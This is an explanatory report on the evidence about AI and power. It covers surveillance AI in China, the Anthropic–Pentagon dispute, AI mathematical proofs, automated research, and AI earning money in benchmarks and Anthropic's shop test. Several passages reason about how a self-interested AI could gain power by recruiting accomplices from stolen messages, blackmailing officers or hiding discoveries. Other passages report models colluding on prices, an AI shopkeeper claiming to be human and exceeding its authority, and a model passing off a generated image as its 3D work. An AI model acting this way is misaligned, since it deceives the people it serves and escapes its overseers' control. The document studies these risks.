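A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom thought mass surveillance would be necessary only under certain conditions, such as if a single malicious person could use biotechnology to kill billions. Bostrom also discussed its dangers.

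### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether surveillance AI helps a government suppress unrest, and whether buying it for that purpose also helps the AI industry. They took records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. In one of these contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

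Police in restless places may buy more AI because they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time and removed nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, AI purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest.

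They also used the weather as a natural experiment, because it affects whether people protest but police purchases can't affect it. An algorithm chose among 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day, to predict local unrest. This predicted unrest was also followed by more AI purchases, with a main estimate of 0.38. That figure depends partly on how the data are randomly divided. The median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

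To find out whether the AI worked, Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where police had already bought more of it. Simplified, their equation was

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + local and seasonal differences

Here, AI is the total amount of AI the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The estimates are 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, one standard deviation of unrest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, it raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less.

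Cameras made the AI more effective, but without AI they did not reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest either, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence that AI reduces the need for labour, which limited the Stasi.

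The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the controls for local conditions included, the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 2 per cent to one of a little over half. This estimate is for weather that favours unrest. In average weather, the estimated effect of a larger stock of AI is almost zero, although this number is hard to interpret because places with more unrest buy more AI. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI helps police contain a surge of unrest than that it reduces the total amount of unrest.

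Beraja and colleagues counted events but did not measure how many people took part or how they felt about the government. The researchers could not observe whether the AI led police to organisers or frightened people into staying at home. News reports may miss events, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The researchers say they are not claiming that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. All the purchases they studied came before modern language models, so the results apply much better to facial recognition than to the automated reading of private messages.

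### What the contracts did for the firms

Beraja and colleagues then followed firms that won their first security contract from a place where recent unrest had been above average. Within two years, these firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. They had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts. Firms without contracts didn't appear to suffer. Contracts gave the winners money and access to large amounts of government data, which they could use to improve other products.

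These contracts may have gone to firms that were about to do well anyway. To check this, Beraja and colleagues compared the firms with others that won contracts from other public bodies in the same restless places. The security contracts led to almost ten more products than the others. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced the difference to about four, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers argue that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one way a contract helps a firm. When they used the weather to identify restless places, the adjusted difference was again about four and was statistically significant.

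A count of software products is also a loose measure of innovation. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the products as small inventions, and the algorithm that sorted them by customer had a median accuracy of 72 per cent. Still, the results suggest a political version of the loop between research and earning, in which a government pays for tools that help it stay in power and the payments help firms build better tools. No one would have to plan this loop, but it would need a government with tax revenue, data and police.

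### Later cases

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites cases from several kinds of state, including the spread of facial recognition from Moscow's metro to other Russian cities. Police in Moscow have used such cameras to detain people on their way to protests, a simple way to prevent unrest if officers are waiting at the station.

In 2025, MIT Technology Review described how Amsterdam had spent years developing software to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city tried hard to make the software fair, but dropped it after a live trial in which it was still biased and did no better than human caseworkers. Amsterdam had plenty of past cases of paperwork errors and fraud to train the software on, while a government looking for coup plotters would have far fewer examples.

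Neither case tests whether surveillance keeps a government in power, so the Chinese study remains the stronger evidence on that question.

### False alarms

A test for something very rare produces mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100 million are plotting against the government. The test catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

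plotters caught = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

innocent people flagged = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one in a hundred people flagged is a plotter, and the test misses ten plotters. Real tests can be much less accurate than this hypothetical one. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray studied the London police's use of live facial recognition in 2019 and could confirm only 8 of its 42 matches as correct.

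False alarms take a lot of work when people have to check them. If each case takes an investigator 40 hours, 101,000 cases take about 2,200 investigators a full year. A large police state could manage that once, but if the test ran every day and flagged different innocent people each time, the state would need more than 800,000 investigators.

Cheap automated follow-up removes much of this burden. An AI could read years of each suspect's messages, check their purchases and travel, and examine their contacts. At $10 a case, one round would cost about $1 million. The follow-up would help less if it made the same mistakes as the original test.

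| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 990 | About 100,000 |
| Follow-up that makes the same mistakes 10 per cent of the time | 980 | About 10,000 |
| Follow-up with independent errors and the same accuracy as the original | 980 | About 100 |

If the two tests' errors are independent, nine out of ten remaining suspects are plotters. But both tests might flag a novelist who researches assassinations and miss a careful plotter who only speaks outdoors. Plotters would also learn what triggers an alarm.

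False alarms restrain only rulers who mind harming innocent people. A dictator could detain all 101,000 suspects, about 0.1 per cent of the population, and accept that nearly all were innocent. He could also refuse them promotions, weapons or permission to travel without telling them why. Arrests on that scale might create new opponents, but secretly restricting people would be less likely to do so.

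### Who sets the limits

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over domestic surveillance. Anthropic had been supplying its model Claude to the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February by the head of Anthropic, explained why the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and agreed that the department makes military decisions.

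Amodei's concern about surveillance was largely with practices that are already legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He wrote that the law had not caught up with this capability.

The department saw no need for the company's restriction. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave Anthropic until the next day to allow "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, added that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. But if buying the records is lawful and analysing them doesn't count as mass surveillance, the department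 could keep that assurance and still do what Amodei wanted to exclude.

Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company, Fortune (2026) reported. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, finding that it violated the company's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse authorised national security work, and that the company's motives, however noble, did not matter.

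The two sides still described the restrictions differently in the autumn. Anthropic said in its October petition for a rehearing that it had agreed to drop all of them except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The government asked the full court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

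The dispute shows that a company can withhold its own model from a government, at considerable harm to itself, but the government can still use another supplier's model or build its own. Anthropic's refusal therefore limited only what Claude would do, whereas a law against buying the records would limit every supplier and agency. The court's worry also applies more widely, because a developer that can build refusals into a government's AI could secretly build in other behaviour, including loyalty to the developer.

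### Seeing and controlling

Someone with good information can act early and against fewer people. A ruler who knows which colonels are unhappy can transfer them before they conspire. An AI acting for itself could search stolen messages for a technician with debts and access to a data centre, or for groups that resent their government as the Tlaxcaltecs resented the Aztecs. Knowing what each person wants or fears could also make the AI's bribes and blackmail more effective.

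Some punishments need only control of computer systems. Software can freeze a bank account, cancel a train ticket, cut off a phone or reject a job application without anyone visiting the target. These measures work as long as banks, railways and employers accept their systems' output. Arresting someone, searching a house or guarding a prison still takes people or robots. A ruler can use surveillance to decide where to send enforcers and so need fewer of them, but they must still be willing to act.

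The Stasi's network of informers was close to its largest size when the East German government lost control in 1989. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew about the march in advance and had assembled thousands of armed police and soldiers, but nobody gave the order to shoot. The Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to rescue the government, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance might have led police to more of the organisers earlier. By October, however, officials could already see the crowd, and the problem was that they would not use force against it.

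Robots that followed orders would have removed that obstacle. An AI without robots could try to control the officers through blackmail, but each officer it threatened would learn that it was hostile and might report it. It would have to keep all of them silent, and its threats would work only if other people were willing to punish what it revealed.

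## Tests of AI in scientific research

Researchers can test part of Bostrom's argument directly by giving an AI system an unsolved problem and checking its answer. This is easiest in mathematics, where AI has made its most striking discoveries. About five years ago, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55 per cent on a test of simple arithmetic problems, compared with 60 per cent for children aged 9 to 12. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were announcing solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

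Mathematics also suits the way developers train AI. An answer is right or wrong, so a model can attempt a huge number of problems and learn from its mistakes. An engineer has to build a new engine to find out whether the design works.

### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the recent results come with a version written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The author, human or AI, writes out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in all the versions. The kernel also follows exact rules, so it doesn't make the kind of mistakes a language model makes.

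A proof that passes this check can still have little value. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Lean also doesn't check whether somebody else proved the result first. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

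In August 2026 OpenAI announced its next list of ten new results, a much stronger one, which it said its model Astra had produced with Lean proofs. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. OpenAI also admitted that Astra had failed on other major problems, but didn't say how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called for a test on a list of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

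### A fixed list of problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a test of AI on unsolved mathematics problems on 1 September. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. To succeed, an AI had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

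Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, so the whole test cost at most $20,400 per system. The systems could write and run code and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access. A separate program then checked whether each submission proved exactly the required statement.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems. GPT-6 Astra, the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. This is better than it sounds, since Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. But it also shows that the impressive results in company announcements came from far more attempts, bigger budgets or better models.

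Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. This count doesn't measure what any one system can do for $300, because it includes all solutions, found with or without AI, and many came from a single release by OpenAI. But it does show that a score from September was a poor guide to what the best unreleased systems could do in October.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

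On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. If each family answered one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can properly compare this with Astra's 3 per cent, because the company didn't publish the problems the model failed to solve.

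The time needed per result is also hard to judge without counting the failures. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours. If each of the other attempts also took three hours, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per success, which would still be remarkably little for a publishable theorem.

OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Because the questions were so specialised, some mathematicians also suspect that the model chose many of them itself.

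Independent checking has covered only part of the collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, because one had a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

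Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics.

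Checking the manuscripts has become a bottleneck. If one specialist needed two weeks for each, checking all 719 would take nearly 28 years. Hundreds of specialists could share the work, but they would have to stop doing their own research. The proof-checking program Lean removes much of this burden in mathematics, but no equivalent program can confirm that a drug is safe or that a missile will hit its target.

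A month before this release, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. That work was far more expensive. A large swarm of agents reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

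### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced an even bigger result on 20 November. In 1859, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. A proof would establish how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number. Many considered the conjecture the most important open problem in pure mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

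Alpöge said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and its contributors had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis.

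| Possible failure | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't really the Riemann Hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
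| A step in the proof is invalid | Several kernels, by different programmers, accepted the exported proof |

Two of the kernels come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) published *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* so that anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and the fastest kernel checked it in under four minutes. He also confirmed the formal proof of a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, but the kernels determined whether the proofs were valid, and other people got the same result.

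The logic is therefore about as certain as a new proof can be, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the argument, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits that he has a limited command of some of the mathematics. In early December the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal followed by two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

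The checks don't show how much of the discovery was Claude's. Alpöge has published a timeline of the work in October and November. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with some of the technical ideas and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". But Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?* Nobody has reported what Claude would have achieved without him, or with an average mathematician in his place.

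*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the result is a warning about much more than mathematics. He argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. He also points out that people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, which answers the usual suspicion that companies pick whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI.

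His argument is weaker for the parts of AI research where each test takes weeks or where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

Mathematics can also be a source of power without any manufacturing. SiliconANGLE says one of Astra's August results bears on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An AI that found a fast way to break widely used encryption could read private messages or steal money using existing computers. None of the published results does this. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that Lean confirmed the result. The hypothesis says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Disproving it would overturn a common assumption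 in computer science, but the resulting method could still be far too slow to use.

### Research on AI itself

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

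Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. If they rated Claude too generously, 26 per cent is too high. Bias is less likely to explain the increase, since a constant bias would have raised the February figure too. But outsiders can't inspect the work, and when Claude leads a project under supervision, a person may still reject bad ideas before they waste computing time.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful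 agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but running a thousand more copies would also require many more supervisors.

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI research, which is compatible with these figures. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining work would limit the pace, as experiments did in the earlier 100-week project. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. In practice, AI also helps people with the remaining work, but it takes some time itself and creates more results for people to check.

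Agents did less well in an outside study of what they can do by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the two resulting papers and rejected both. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

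This is a better test of research than a coding benchmark because the agents had to decide what to try and what their results meant. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors knew the questions well but may have preferred work that resembled their own.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that produced acceptable work three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about one time in 16. The study is more useful for showing where the agents had trouble. They could build and run experiments but didn't turn them into convincing research, which is the part of the job with the slowest and least certain feedback. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may not fail in the same way.

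The study also helps explain why a company's internal figures can look so much better. An Anthropic researcher can give Claude the parts of a project it does well and do the rest themselves. This may speed up the company's research considerably, but it doesn't show that Claude could run the whole project.

### Work in the laboratory

In biology, ideas have to be tested on real cells and chemicals. Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and new ones sometimes lead to tools for medicine or industry. But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, published by the New York Times the same month.

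The dispute is about credit, not whether the enzyme system is real, but it makes the case weak evidence of independent invention. Measuring Claude's contribution would require knowing what the Copenhagen group had already found, what it told Claude, and whether it would soon have taken the next step itself. A fairer test would give the same unpublished data to several teams, some with AI and some without, and compare their discoveries.

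If scientists routinely share unpublished findings with an AI, its owner might also gain an advantage that depends little on the AI's intelligence. In Kokotajlo's terms, a company that could learn from everyone's private research would gain secrets without discovering them. Contracts and privacy rules may forbid this, but an AI acting for itself might ignore them.

The best experiment on whether AI helps with physical laboratory work is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic material.

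Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

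The trial is much stronger evidence than a company's anecdote because participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar apart from the AI. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. It does show that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. The trial was published in February 2026, and by October nobody appeared to have run a similar one with newer models.

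The trial also provides little evidence about experts. A trained biologist already knows how to keep cells alive and may mainly need a better idea about what to try. An AI that controlled laboratory robots wouldn't need to teach anyone to use a pipette. But an AI without robots or skilled accomplices would have to rely on people it could recruit, some of whom might be no more skilled than the trial's participants. Bostrom's claim that one pliable human would probably be enough looks doubtful for this kind of work, at least with the models of 2025.

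### Evidence of a research superpower

Most of these tests cover only work done long before a technology could help anyone gain power. The mathematical results involve no physical testing or manufacturing. The AI companies' figures cover software research, which still depends on chips made by other firms. The enzyme claim is about a discovery, and there is no evidence that it has led to a product competitors can't match.

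Even in mathematics, the recent results don't show one system ahead of the rest of the world combined. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September, and Anthropic's result on the Riemann Hypothesis followed only 73 days later. Both companies may be far ahead of everyone else at some kinds of mathematics, but each has a close rival in the other. They also publish many of their results, which anyone can build on.

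Unpublished results could matter more than published ones. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October manuscripts, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. The public therefore sees the best systems late and doesn't choose which problems they work on. A company or state that wanted to turn discoveries into power would have good reason to keep the most useful ones secret, so the absence of a known superpower is only modest evidence that nobody is close to one.

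In a convincing test, independent experts would first choose a long list of unsolved problems in many fields, including medicine, materials, energy and electronics. One AI system, with whatever laboratories its owner could provide, would then compete for a year or two against everyone else in the world, who could use their own AI. The experts would record every failure. If the system solved more of the important problems than everyone else combined, and independent laboratories confirmed that the solutions worked, it would meet Bostrom's standard for technology research.

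FrontierMath Erdős already has some of these features. If one system had solved 40 of its 68 problems while everybody else, using all other AI systems, had solved ten, that would be good evidence of a superpower in this small part of mathematics. It would be weak evidence of one in chemistry or engineering, where the system would have to order materials, run experiments and recover from accidents.

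To turn such a lead into military power, the owner would usually still have to manufacture and deploy the invention before its rivals do. A smaller lead might be enough for software, which the owner could copy instantly. Evaluators who want early warning should therefore watch cryptography and computer security especially closely, because a single discovery in those fields could be useful immediately.

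## Tests and records of AI earning money and buying influence

An AI's ability to earn money is easier to test than its ability to do research, because the result is a bank balance. But the balance doesn't show who may spend the money or what it will buy. To gain power by earning money, an AI would have to earn more than it cost to run, keep control of the money and find people willing to sell it influence. Current systems are getting better at earning, but people still own nearly all the money these systems make.

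### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, built the best-known simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to manage. Each task was simple, but the models often got worse at the job over time. Backlund and Petersson noted that people could use the ability to acquire capital and manage resources for good or harm. According to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*, one of the best early models failed strangely, reporting a financial cybercrime to the FBI and declaring its business metaphysically impossible.

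Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. Each model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for its site. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute other goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A model goes bankrupt if it can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

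| Model or strategy | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 |

The models' scores are from September 2026. The human figure of $63,000 is Andon Labs' own estimate of what a skilled person might make, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports. Astra made about a quarter of that. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. But Astra beat the next best model by more than $4,000, or about five months of progress at that rate, so scores may rise faster than the trend suggests.

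Astra multiplied its starting money 31-fold in a year, but it couldn't repeat that with one machine. A second year of the same sales would add another $15,000 and only double the balance. To keep growing at the original rate, it would have to open many more sites and manage them all at once. Most tests of AI sellers cover a single shop, but the newer benchmark *AutoVend* (2026) examines how performance changes with the size of the operation.

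Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price fixing like this between real competitors is usually illegal. The broken deal is only weak evidence against Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AIs would work together, because each model had a reason to care only about its own balance.

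### Freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether anyone would pay for an AI's work, which a simulated customer can't show. They used real projects, such as architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. They collected 240 projects from professionals on the freelance site Upwork (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The projects had cost clients $143,991 in total, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

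The AI receives the client's instructions and files. For each project, three human experts then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of its freelance jobs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase comes from larger budgets and better software around the models, including a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had seen only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the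 American government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would have completed 14.6 per cent.

A freelancer that fails five times out of six would not automatically make a profit. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project on computing. If it always spent the full amount, each accepted project would cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

once the failures are included. Half of the projects had cost the client $200 or less. The AI could do much better by choosing work it was good at, and the early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But it would have to know beforehand which jobs it could do.

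Current systems aren't good at judging this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with the human experts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the experts did. One reason is that judging requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its poor 3D model. An AI that can't detect such faults would send bad work to clients and soon lose their trust.

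The researchers also left out projects that need physical labour, direct contact with clients or a long wait for results. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A whole job also includes finding the client, agreeing on the work and dealing with complaints.

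### Anthropic's shop

As a test, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Claude's instructions in *Project Vend*, which were to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and to avoid going bankrupt. The shopkeeper, which Anthropic called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the company's messaging system.

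Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, lost money in the first phase, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed how the shop worked.

| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold goods at a loss | The inventory system always showed what it had paid | It usually set prices that left a profit |
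| It promised low prices and fast delivery without checking | It had to research both before answering | Prices and waiting times rose but were realistic |
| It gave away too much | A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, managed it as chief executive | Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled |

Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks the required checks helped most. The AI manager, which acted as chief executive, approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it denied, and it and the AI shopkeeper sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. An owner who used copies of one AI to supervise each other in a much larger company might have the same trouble.

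Claudius still made serious mistakes. It was ready to agree to a contract for onions that a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee stepped in. After a report of shoplifting, it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. It also announced that an employee had become the company's real chief executive after a vote that nobody had properly counted. People had to correct these errors, deliver the goods and stock the shelves. Claudius could research suppliers but couldn't pay them without a person's help.

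Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training Claude to be helpful, which made it act more like a friend than a trader. If so, the shop may understate what an AI with its own aims could earn, because such an AI would have no reason to please customers at its own expense. It would still need to know the laws that apply to its trades, such as the one on onions.

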